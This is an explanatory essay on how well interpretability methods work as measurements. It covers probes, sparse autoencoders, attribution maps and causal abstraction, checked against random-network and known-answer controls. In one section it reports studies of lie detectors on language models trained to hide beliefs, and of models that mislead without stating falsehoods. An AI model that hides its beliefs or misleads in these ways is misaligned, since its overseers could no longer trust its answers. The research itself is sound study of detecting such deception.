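| Disabling one transistor at a time | 1,565 had no effect, 1,560 stopped all three games, and the other 385 stopped one or two | Transistors carry out simple steps such as addition, not games |
| Relating each transistor's switching to the brightness of the latest pixel | Some followed brightness closely | The five examples shown had no direct role in setting brightness |
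| Averaging activity over small areas, as fMRI does | Different rhythms in different areas, much like a brain's | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one area's past activity helps to predict another's | Some correct connections, but none from the accumulator to the registers in Pitfall | The accumulator does affect the registers |
| Reducing all the activity to six patterns | Some patterns matched the chip's clock and its signal for reading or writing memory | These signals are real but reveal little about how the chip processes information |

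The second row is the most relevant to networks, because disabling a transistor is a perfect causal intervention. A transistor that is necessary for Donkey Kong but for neither of the other games may belong to a circuit that adds numbers, which the other games did not use while starting up. A researcher who called it the Donkey Kong transistor could therefore be wrong about its function.

The study is less damaging to careful work on networks than it may seem. Starting a game uses much of the chip at once, and Jonas and Kording say the results could have been more meaningful if they had made the chip repeat a single operation. Interpretability researchers can often do something similar, for example by using thousands of sentences that differ only in whether the subject is plural. But Jonas and Kording could recognise the wrong answers only because engineers had designed the chip and could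 say what each part was for. Training sets a network's weights, so nobody has a similar account of its parts to check the results against.

### What it takes for a network to represent something

Representing a property requires more than carrying information about it. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, draws three conditions from the philosophy of cognitive science:

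- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the system uses that information to do its task.
- Misrepresentation: the activations could be wrong about the property for some input.

A successful probe establishes the first condition. The second is harder to establish, even with full access. Researchers know exactly how the later layers transform the numbers, but Harding points out that this shows very little about how those layers handle a property such as being plural. A probe is one guess at how the later layers read the information, and other probes may be equally good guesses. Harding therefore requires that an intervention leave every plausible probe unable to read the information. If a probe assigns a 95% probability to a noun being singular, its uncertainty is 0.29 bits. An intervention that lowers that probability to 50% raises the uncertainty to 1 bit,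 the maximum for two options.

The intervention must also change nothing else. To complete "The man with the children … at us", a model has to choose between "waves" and "wave". The correct choice requires information about number (that "man" is singular) and about grammar (that the verb belongs to "man" and not to "children"). If an intervention on number also damages the information about grammar, we can't tell from a wrong answer which of the two the model was using.

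The third condition lets researchers use a model's representations to explain its mistakes. Harding imagines a model that wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, perhaps because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. A researcher could test this explanation by altering the activations until the probes classify "waltzes" as a noun. If the model then judges the sentence to be grammatical, that supports the explanation.

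*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding's conditions apply only relative to a task. The same activations could represent number in one task but not in another, which makes the explanation less general. This matters little for grammar but a good deal for belief, because someone who believes that it is raining can use that belief to choose a coat, answer a question or tell a lie.

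### Whether probes detect belief

Levinstein and Herrmann tested a method by Azaria and Mitchell, whose paper has the title *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They trained probes on true and false statements about such topics as animals, cities and chemical elements, using activations from LLaMA 30b, an early open model. They then tried the probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The ranges are for three layers:

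| Test statements | Plain | Negated | Negated, after some training on other negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

Guessing would be right about 50% of the time. A probe that ignored the word "not" would classify a statement and its negation the same way, so it would be right about 18% of the time on the negated facts. The actual scores fall between these two figures, which suggests that the probes responded partly to the topic or wording rather than to whether the whole sentence was true.

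A method by Burns and colleagues avoids labels. It trains a probe on pairs consisting of a statement and its negation, and penalises it by

(1 − p₊ − p₋)² + (the smaller of p₊ and p₋)²

where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities it gives to the two sentences. The first term makes them add up to 1, and the second pushes them apart. Answers of 0.6 and 0.4 have a penalty of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 have a penalty of only 0.0001, so the probe learns to give extreme answers however uncertain the model may be. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried it, the probes achieved low penalties but were right only 50 to 57% of the time. At the last layer they gave plain sentences an average of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04. They had learned to detect "not".

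More varied training sentences can fix that fault. The underlying problem is harder to fix because researchers can only train and test probes on statements whose truth is settled. For these statements, "true" coincides with "true and commonly believed" or "true and easy to verify online". A probe that detected one of these properties instead would pass the test, then fail on the disputed questions where people most want to know what a model believes.

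Even an accurate probe may not measure the model's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate this with someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but the uncle does not believe them or act on them.

In their later paper, the same two philosophers propose four requirements for a belief-like state, which a network can meet to varying degrees. The state should be accurate about matters the model is in a position to know. It should be coherent, so that two ways of stating the same fact, such as "Anna is taller than Ben" and "Ben is shorter than Anna", get the same reading. It should be uniform, so that one way of reading it works for every subject. The model should also use the state. For example, a researcher could push the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry"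 towards falsehood. If the model then advised someone going out in the rain to take a newspaper instead of an umbrella, that would be evidence that it uses the state.

Of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria for belief, the hardest to find has been uniformity, which requires a model to encode truth the same way across subjects. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained probes separately on different tasks and found that the probes had little in common. It concluded that language models probably have several task-dependent ways of encoding truth. This is a strong reason not to trust a probe on a subject it wasn't trained on, but a weaker reason to deny that models have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein include uniformity partly because it makes a state useful to researchers, and a more sophisticated probe might find a common pattern that simple ones miss.

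Newer probes do much better on ordinary statements. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), a truth probe ranked a random true statement above a random false one 92% of the time in one model and 99% in another. The paper still warns that the probe may track how coherent or likely a statement is. The paper used the probe on falsehoods that people of a past era believed, which sound more plausible than the false statements in the probe's training data.

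In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested four lie detectors on 13 models trained to hide a belief. The models' written reasoning still revealed the belief, which gave separate evidence that they held it. When models were simply prompted to lie, all four detectors had worked better on more capable models. On the 13 trained models, the two activation probes and a detector based on output probabilities did much worse. Only the detector that read the written reasoning still did well, averaging 82% accuracy over lies and honest replies. Cooney attributes part of this result to choosing models whose reasoning revealed the belief, which resembles the endogenous validation that Devereaux describes. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

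Even a perfect measurement of what a model believes would not show whether it is being deceptive. Philosophers usually define lying as asserting something one does not believe, and deception as intentionally causing a false belief, which a person can do with a true statement. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some language models reliably mislead without saying anything false. A detector that looks for falsehoods is poorly suited to detecting such replies. Intentions are similarly hard to identify. Believing that a house is on fire differs from intending to set it on fire, but both involve representing a burning house, so finding that representation does not show which attitude the model has, if it has either.

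When a model is asked about its internal states, its answer may come from what it has read about language models rather than from access to those states. Williams and colleagues describe how researchers began to distinguish the two by testing whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than a second model trained on the first one's outputs. In other experiments, researchers inserted a concept into a model's activations and asked whether the model detected it. Critics replied that a model may detect that something has changed without having direct access to what was inserted.

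### Interpretations as tools for prediction and control

Some researchers prefer to proceed without an agreed definition of belief. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) reject the search for a single true algorithm inside a network and treat explanations as "useful models that enable prediction, manipulation, and control". Because several explanations may fit the same recordings, they want researchers to report how uncertain each one is.

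Depending on its settings, a sparse autoencoder may find one feature for Paris or separate features for Paris as a capital and Paris as a centre of fashion. This is a problem if the network has a single correct set of parts, but Williams and colleagues doubt that it does. They draw a comparison with biology, where some scientists study cells and others study organs without either level being the real one. They would judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose.

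The same approach can apply to belief without looking inside the model. Smolin (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asks whether one number inferred from a model's outputs, read as a degree of belief, predicts its responses to new prompts. Suppose a model's answers suggest a 70% belief that a patient has an infection, and the model is then told that missing an infection counts as 3 units of harm and treating a healthy patient as 5. The expected harm is 0.7 × 3, or 2.1, without treatment and 0.3 × 5, or 1.5, with it, so the model should recommend treatment. If needless treatment counts as 8 units, the expected harm of treating rises to 2.4, and the model should advise against it. Smolin found that highly capable models are usefully described as holding beliefs, and that predictability generally rises with capability. This is good evidence that the description is useful, but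 it does not identify any state inside the models.

To be useful, an explanation must also answer a clear question. In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) distinguish calculating a number from interpreting it. Some explanations answer a definite question, such as what would have to change in a loan application for the model to approve it. Others are meant to show which parts of the input were "important", but different methods give very different answers, so they cannot all be measuring the same thing.

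The pragmatic view works best where people can check the results. An auditor can define a lie by behaviour. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* counts a model as lying when it has been told to deceive and gives a wrong answer to something it otherwise answers correctly. A probe that detects such lies is useful whatever it reads. But the people who most need a lie detector want it for models whose lies nobody has yet discovered, and Cooney's results show how sharply performance can fall when the kind of lie changes. To expect the probe to work on those models, they need some idea of what it responds to, which the pragmatic view leaves open.

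Changing a system's behavior by altering one part can similarly mislead researchers about what that part does. Disabling a particular transistor can reliably stop Donkey Kong from starting, but this doesn't mean the transistor will matter in every game with similar content. Likewise, a direction that makes a model's answers more honest may work by making them more cautious. A researcher could test this with questions whose honest answer is a confident one. If strengthening the direction made the model hedge on those too, it would be wrong to label the direction "honesty".

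## How interpretability methods perform when tested as measurements

Laboratories check an instrument by running a blank, a sample that contains none of the substance the instrument should detect. The dead salmon was a blank for brain-imaging software. A network with random weights, which has learned nothing, is the obvious blank for a method of interpreting neural networks. Researchers can make one in seconds, but nobody can produce a human brain with normal anatomy and no experience.

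### Sentiment in a network that has learned nothing

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a copy of BERT, an early language model, with random weights. They averaged the activations over each sentence, reduced each layer's averages to a set of main patterns, and checked whether each pattern correlated with the sentence's sentiment. Some correlations passed p < 0.05 without correction for the number of tests, which is the same mistake that the dead salmon study demonstrated. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge in the revised version of the paper that this correction removes the correlations.

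In a second result, which the correction does not explain, a probe trained on the random network's activations classified the sentiment of new sentences better than chance. This was possible because random layers scramble information about words without necessarily destroying it. Suppose the network starts with the vector (1, 0) for "superb" and (0, 1) for "dull", and a random layer turns any vector (x, y) into (2x + y, x + y). "Superb" becomes (2, 1) and "dull" becomes (1, 1). A probe that doubles the first number and subtracts three times the second gets 1 for "superb" and −1 for "dull". The network only keeps the two words distinct, and the probe learns from the labelled reviews which of them is praise.

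Méloux and colleagues therefore recommend comparing a trained network with randomised copies of itself as well as with guessing. The researcher applies the same method to B copies and calculates

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the trained network) ÷ (B + 1)

The test compared the trained network with 20 randomised copies, so the trained network had to beat all of them to reach significance (p = 1/21, or 0.048). In trained BERT, probes for sentiment beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but they did not significantly beat the randomised copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, significantly beat the copies only in the middle layers, and the effects were much smaller than in the comparison with guessing.

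Despite the sentiment result, BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. Its advantage over the copies grew in the later layers, and a test with only 20 copies is coarse. Film reviews are also an easy case, since a list of the words in a review often reveals the verdict. Sentences such as "not nearly as dull as I feared" would better test what training added, because their individual words suggest the opposite verdict.

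The proposed test also needs a correction for multiple comparisons if researchers apply it to every layer. For BERT's 12 layers, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05 ÷ 12, or about 0.004, and p cannot get that low with fewer than 239 copies. Comparing the trained network's best layer with the best layer of each copy would require fewer copies. Permutation tests for brain maps use a similar method when they record the largest cluster from each shuffle.

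### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar check on sparse autoencoders. These produce too many features for people to examine, so researchers usually have a language model describe each feature from passages that activate it. The language model then uses the description to judge whether marked words in a passage activate the feature. The feature's score is higher the more often these judgments are right.

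Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the random versions scored noticeably lower in the smallest.

Another control kept the trained weights but gave every word a new random vector each time it appeared. Scores fell to about chance. This control is closer to the dead salmon than a random network is, because the salmon's brain carried no information about the photographs, while a random network carries a good deal of information about its text. The scoring method therefore passes the strictest blank test, but it does not distinguish what a network has learned from what was already in its input.

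Heap and colleagues partly defend the autoencoders. Suppose a word's vector x is a combination of a few features, so that x = Dz, where z lists how strongly each feature is present and D contains their directions. A random layer that multiplies x by W produces WDz, which combines the same features in new directions. An autoencoder that finds these features is describing something the random network does, but the network is only passing on the features in its input. Real layers are more complicated, but in small simulations, random layers seemed to preserve such structure and perhaps sharpen it.

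The features of trained and random models did differ. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. A feature that responds only to "Paris" has an entropy of zero, and one that responds equally to eight words has log₂ 8, or 3 bits. Entropy rose through the layers of trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more general concepts, and tended to be lower in random models. The score did not reflect this difference because a feature for a single word is easy to describe. A high score is therefore good evidence that a description fits a feature but weak evidence that the network learned the concept.

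In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used activations from trained language models and randomised part of the autoencoder instead of the network. In one baseline, the feature directions were fixed at random values. In another, they could move but had to stay close to their random starting points. In a third, the part that determines which inputs activate each feature stayed random.

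| Test | Fully trained autoencoder | Partly random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in activations reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Identifying a concept from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted changes to the model's answers | 0.72 | 0.73 |

All three baselines had parts that could learn. In one, each direction had to stay "close" to its starting direction, meaning a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. This left room for a learned component of up to √(1 − 0.8²), or 0.6, at right angles to the start. In Gemma 2 2B, the main model tested, two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so a direction could move a long way towards a real feature and still count as close to its start. The comparison shows that learning the remaining parts adds little to the usual scores, but not that random features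 are as good as learned ones.

### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can check a method for false alarms by running it on a blank, a case with nothing to detect. They also need cases where they already know what is there, to check whether the method detects it.

Korznikov and colleagues tested four kinds of autoencoder on artificial data made from 3,200 known features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each autoencoder the correct number of features and the correct number active. When all features were equally common, one kind recovered 99.9% of them. Another reproduced about 67% of the variation in the data but recovered only three features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real language models, all four reproduced about 71% of the variation. The best recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered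 7 to 9%, mainly the most common ones. Reproducing the activations well is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features, at least for data of this kind.

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested attribution methods, which score each pixel's importance to a network's decision. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. In the first, a faint watermark appeared on 80% of the dog images and 20% of the cat images, so it was a useful clue. In the second, it appeared on half of each. In the third, it never appeared in training.

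The networks trained with the watermark as a clue clearly used it. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their performance fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on new pictures in which the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. An attribution map should therefore have marked the watermark as more important for these networks than for the others. But all five methods tested marked it as important for every network, including those that had never seen one. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance assigned to that area, while whether the watermark had been a clue in training explained at most 3%.

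Networks in the second condition may have used the uninformative watermark in order to subtract it from the picture, much as a classifier can use a voxel that records only breathing. This could explain their maps, but not the maps in the third condition, where the networks had no opportunity to learn such a subtraction. The maps also looked much like the output of a simple edge detector, which does not involve the network.

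A method can pass this kind of test for one use and fail it for another. In *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025) trained networks on about 45,000 scans of brain anatomy to predict measurements such as the volume of the caudate nucleus, a structure deep in the brain. They adjusted each measurement so that only one region carried information about it. When they removed that region from the scans to confirm this, the networks' accuracy dropped almost to zero. A good explanation map should highlight that region and little else.

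On brain scans, GradCAM, a widely used method, often missed the region relevant to the task. Another method, layer-wise relevance propagation, highlighted large areas unrelated to the task. SmoothGrad, a simpler method, was consistently accurate. The ranking reversed on ordinary photographs, where SmoothGrad did worse than the other two. A method's success on photographs is therefore not evidence that it will work on brain scans.

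Siegel and colleagues also show why such tests are necessary. They applied several methods to one network that estimates age from brain scans, and two of the methods produced maps that contradicted each other, though either would have looked plausible alone. Layer-wise relevance propagation suggested that the network relied more on the brain's fluid-filled ventricles in people with multiple sclerosis than in healthy people, while SmoothGrad suggested that it relied on them less.

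### When several explanations fit

Even when a method passes these tests, more than one explanation may still fit the data. An explanation is identifiable if only one of the candidates could have produced the available data. Méloux and colleagues give a minimal example of a network whose explanation is not identifiable. Its input is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1.

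A researcher wants to know which units produce the output, and tests each candidate circuit by switching off the units outside it:

| | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 0, A set to 1 | Input 0, B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three circuits match the network on ordinary inputs, so more ordinary data cannot distinguish them. Choosing the simplest circuit does not help either, because the two smallest are equally simple. Setting the units' values directly rules out both of those and leaves the correct circuit. The researcher knew which units to set in this case, but in a large network, most of the work is finding interventions that distinguish the candidates.

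*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study from the same group, counted the explanations that pass testing in a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network had two hidden layers of three units and was trained to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute this function, called XOR. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether the first is 1 without the second, or the second without the first.

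They first looked for parts of the network that could do the task alone and found 85 that made no errors. These averaged about 536 consistent interpretations each in terms of logical steps, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. They then took two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where each might be running. They found 159 placements that passed every intervention test, including some for each algorithm.

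These totals somewhat exaggerate the disagreement, because they count the same algorithm found in two places as two explanations, and many of the 85 parts must overlap. But a researcher who only wanted to know which of the two algorithms the network uses still could not have found out.

It is unclear how far this applies to language models. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first kind of search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second, which suggests that the problem is worse in large models. On the other hand, training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions, and language models learn a vast number of tasks. The problem also appeared in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, where the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

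### How much the translation may do

The second kind of search uses causal abstraction, a formal account of what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. The researcher looks for a map from the network's states to the algorithm's variables, then tests the map by swapping states between inputs.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. If the researcher replaces its value with the one from a sentence where the first person gives, the algorithm answers "Kristi". The swap succeeds if replacing the corresponding part of the network's state has the same effect on the network's answer. Interchange intervention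 accuracy is the share of swaps that succeed.

Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be as complicated as one likes, any algorithm that solves the task passes this test in any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as sentences can.
- No layer gives two different inputs the same state.
- In every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
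- The network solves the task.

The second condition matters because, if every sentence leaves a different state, a sufficiently flexible map can identify the sentence from its state. The map can then calculate the variable itself and write back a state that produces the required answer, in which case the algorithm is running in the map rather than in the network.

The experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. With a flexible map, Pythia models with random weights reached 100% accuracy on swaps not used to train the map. With linear maps, which can only rotate or reflect the network's states, accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's ability to do the task and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model. The test is therefore informative if the network stores its variables in a linear form, but researchers learn almost nothing from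 it if they make no assumption about the form.

This is the coordination problem from the history of thermometry. If f in X = f(Y) can be any function, any set of readings can stand for any temperatures. For language models, linearity has some support as a working assumption. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a causal variable stored in non-linear form in a pretrained large language model. Small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols do contain such variables, and Sutter and colleagues think the evidence for non-linear storage is growing. The lack of examples in large models is also weaker evidence for linearity than it seems, because researchers have mostly searched with linear tools.

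Neuroscientists make the same assumption when they use linear regression to relate brain recordings to a computer model. Some critics consider even linear maps too permissive, and others consider them too restrictive.

### Interventions that mislead

The network with units A and B also shows how switching off a unit can give the wrong answer. When the input is 1, switching off either unit alone leaves the output at 1 because the other unit still produces it. Someone who tested one unit at a time would conclude that neither matters, although switching off both changes the output to 0. Researchers call this the hydra effect when it occurs in language models. Many transistors in Jonas and Kording's microprocessor also had no effect when disabled one at a time, and such a test cannot distinguish redundant transistors from unused ones.

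The opposite error is to change a network's behaviour through a route that the network does not normally use. Suppose a state consists of two numbers. The first is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, but later layers do not use it. The second is always 0 in ordinary text, but a positive value would make the network produce a plural verb. The network normally gets its information about whether the subject is plural from somewhere else.

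A researcher now tests the direction (1, 1), which involves both numbers equally. The singular state is (−1, 0) and the plural state is (1, 0). To swap only the part that lies along (1, 1), the researcher adds

[(1, 0) · (1, 1) − (−1, 0) · (1, 1)] ÷ 2 × (1, 1) = (1, 1)

to the singular state, which gives (0, 1). The second number is now positive, so the network chooses a plural verb. The intervention had exactly the predicted effect, yet the first number has no influence and the second carries no information about the subject.

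Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that real interventions can activate dormant pathways like this one. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu and colleagues replied that an explanation found this way still lets people predict and control the network. That defence is fair if the aim is control, but the explanation would still mislead someone who wants to know how the network normally chooses its verbs.

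Simple controls can expose the fault in this example. Swapping each number separately has no effect, which would be odd if the direction as a whole carried the information. Comparing altered states with natural ones would also show that the state (0, 1) never occurs in ordinary text. Swapping in a complete state from a real sentence avoids artificial states but reveals less about which part of the state matters.

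In the fourth row of Korznikov and colleagues' comparison, partly random features were as good as trained ones for making targeted changes to a model's answers. A researcher with tens of thousands of directions to choose from can probably combine several to produce the required change, even if none of them represents a concept. Steering experiments therefore also need random features as a control. Successful steering is only weak evidence that a feature's label is correct unless random features do much worse.

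Interventions remain the best evidence about what a network uses. Suppose researchers choose a direction in a network's activation space using one set of sentences and test it on another. They find that swapping the value along that direction changes only the verb, that the altered activations resemble natural ones, and that equally large changes in random directions have no effect. These results would establish that information along the chosen direction affects the choice of verb in sentences of that kind. A second pathway might still carry the same information, and the direction might behave differently in other kinds of sentences.

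### Geography, emotion, belief and self-knowledge

The more psychological a label sounds, the further what it implies goes beyond what a probe or an intervention measures. Two of Méloux and colleagues' probing experiments show how a suitable control narrows the claim.

One study repeated an earlier search for a model of the world inside language models. It fed place names to a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and trained probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the activations. It compared the trained model with copies that kept the trained word vectors but had random weights in the later layers. Probes on the word vectors alone accounted for about 12% of the variation in location, far more than guessing would. The trained layers improved only slightly on the random ones, although by the last layers the difference was about 25 times what chance variation between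 copies would explain.

A z-score of 25 clearly shows that the later layers add something, but it does not show that they add much, a distinction Klein stressed for brain maps. Because the baseline word vectors were themselves learned in training, the comparison tests what the later layers contribute, not what the whole model learned. The experiment supports the claim that activations for place names contain information about location. Calling this a world model suggests that the network uses the information, for example to work out which of two cities is farther north, and the probes did not test that.

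The other experiment, on film reviews, used 1,000 sentences and 20 randomised copies, and its construct was the opinion that a text expresses. Even a probe that clearly beat the copies would not have measured an emotion in the model, because identifying the emotion in a text does not require feeling it. To support a claim about a model's own emotional state, researchers would need to separate that state from the emotion a text describes. They could use texts in which a cheerful narrator describes someone else's misery, and check whether the supposed state follows the narrator, the other person or neither. They would also need to show that the state influences tasks unrelated to emotional language. Finding a direction for "sadness" that makes a model write sad sentences does not meet this requirement, because a direction for the topic of sadness would do the same.

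Studies of belief have come further, partly because researchers tested rival interpretations. Cooney used models with hidden beliefs, so the correct answer was known, as it was with the watermark, and the tests exposed a weakness in the activation probes. Support for the truth probe in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* is weaker because it comes from accuracy on ordinary statements. Running the probe on randomised copies of the model would show how much of that accuracy comes from the statements' wording. A high score on those copies would show that accuracy on these statements is poor evidence of beliefs, though it would not prove that the trained model has none.

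Tests of a model's self-knowledge have to rule out other ways of reaching the same answer. If a model predicts its own behaviour better than a second model trained on its outputs, this is evidence that the first model has some privileged information about itself, provided the second is equally capable and has seen enough examples. When researchers insert a concept into a model's activations and the model reports it, they also need trials with no insertion, trials with a random change of the same size, and questions whose correct answer is no. Without those questions, an insertion that only made the model more likely to say yes would look like self-knowledge. Passing all three controls would be evidence that the model can detect and name certain changes to its activations, which is a narrower ability than knowing its own beliefs or feelings.

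### Remedies from brain imaging

Méloux and colleagues sort the failures of interpretability into four kinds: random error, explanations that fit badly, several explanations that fit equally well, and measuring something other than what the conclusion is about. Brain imaging has had all four problems, and some of its remedies are easier to apply to interpretability than others.

| Problem | Remedy in brain imaging | Counterpart for networks |
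|---|---|---|
| False alarms | Correct for the number of tests, and run the analysis on scans of people at rest | Make the same correction, and run the analysis on randomised networks |
| Selecting and measuring on the same data | Measure the effect in new participants | Measure it on new inputs, and on new kinds of input |
| Results that depend on the analyst's choices | Compare analyses and publish the map without a threshold | Repeat the analysis with other settings and report every explanation that fits |
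| A measure that reflects something else | Use new tasks, brain stimulation and evidence from brain damage | Use known answers, rival labels and controlled interventions |

The remedies for false alarms are easier to apply to networks. Scans of people at rest are an imperfect blank, as the signal from a large vein showed, whereas researchers control exactly what is randomised in a network. They can randomise one layer to test whether it matters, or use a partly trained copy to test what the rest of the training added. According to Méloux and colleagues, several of these checks take no more computation than running the model once.

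They also want researchers to say in advance which behaviour they are explaining, which kinds of explanation they will consider and how they will measure error. If several explanations fit equally well, researchers should report all of them. Like publishing brain maps without a threshold, this keeps readers from mistaking one analyst's choice for the only possible result. Reporting every explanation is harder when there are thousands, and nobody has a good way to summarise so many circuits.

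The remedy for small samples in brain imaging does not transfer fully to interpretability. An interpretability researcher can test a million sentences overnight, but if they all go through one network, the sample of networks is still one. A precise account of one language model may not hold for another that started from different random weights, just as a precise map of one person's brain does not show how other people's brains differ. To support a claim about language models in general, researchers would have to repeat the measurement on models trained from different starting points, which for the largest models costs far more than scanning another volunteer.
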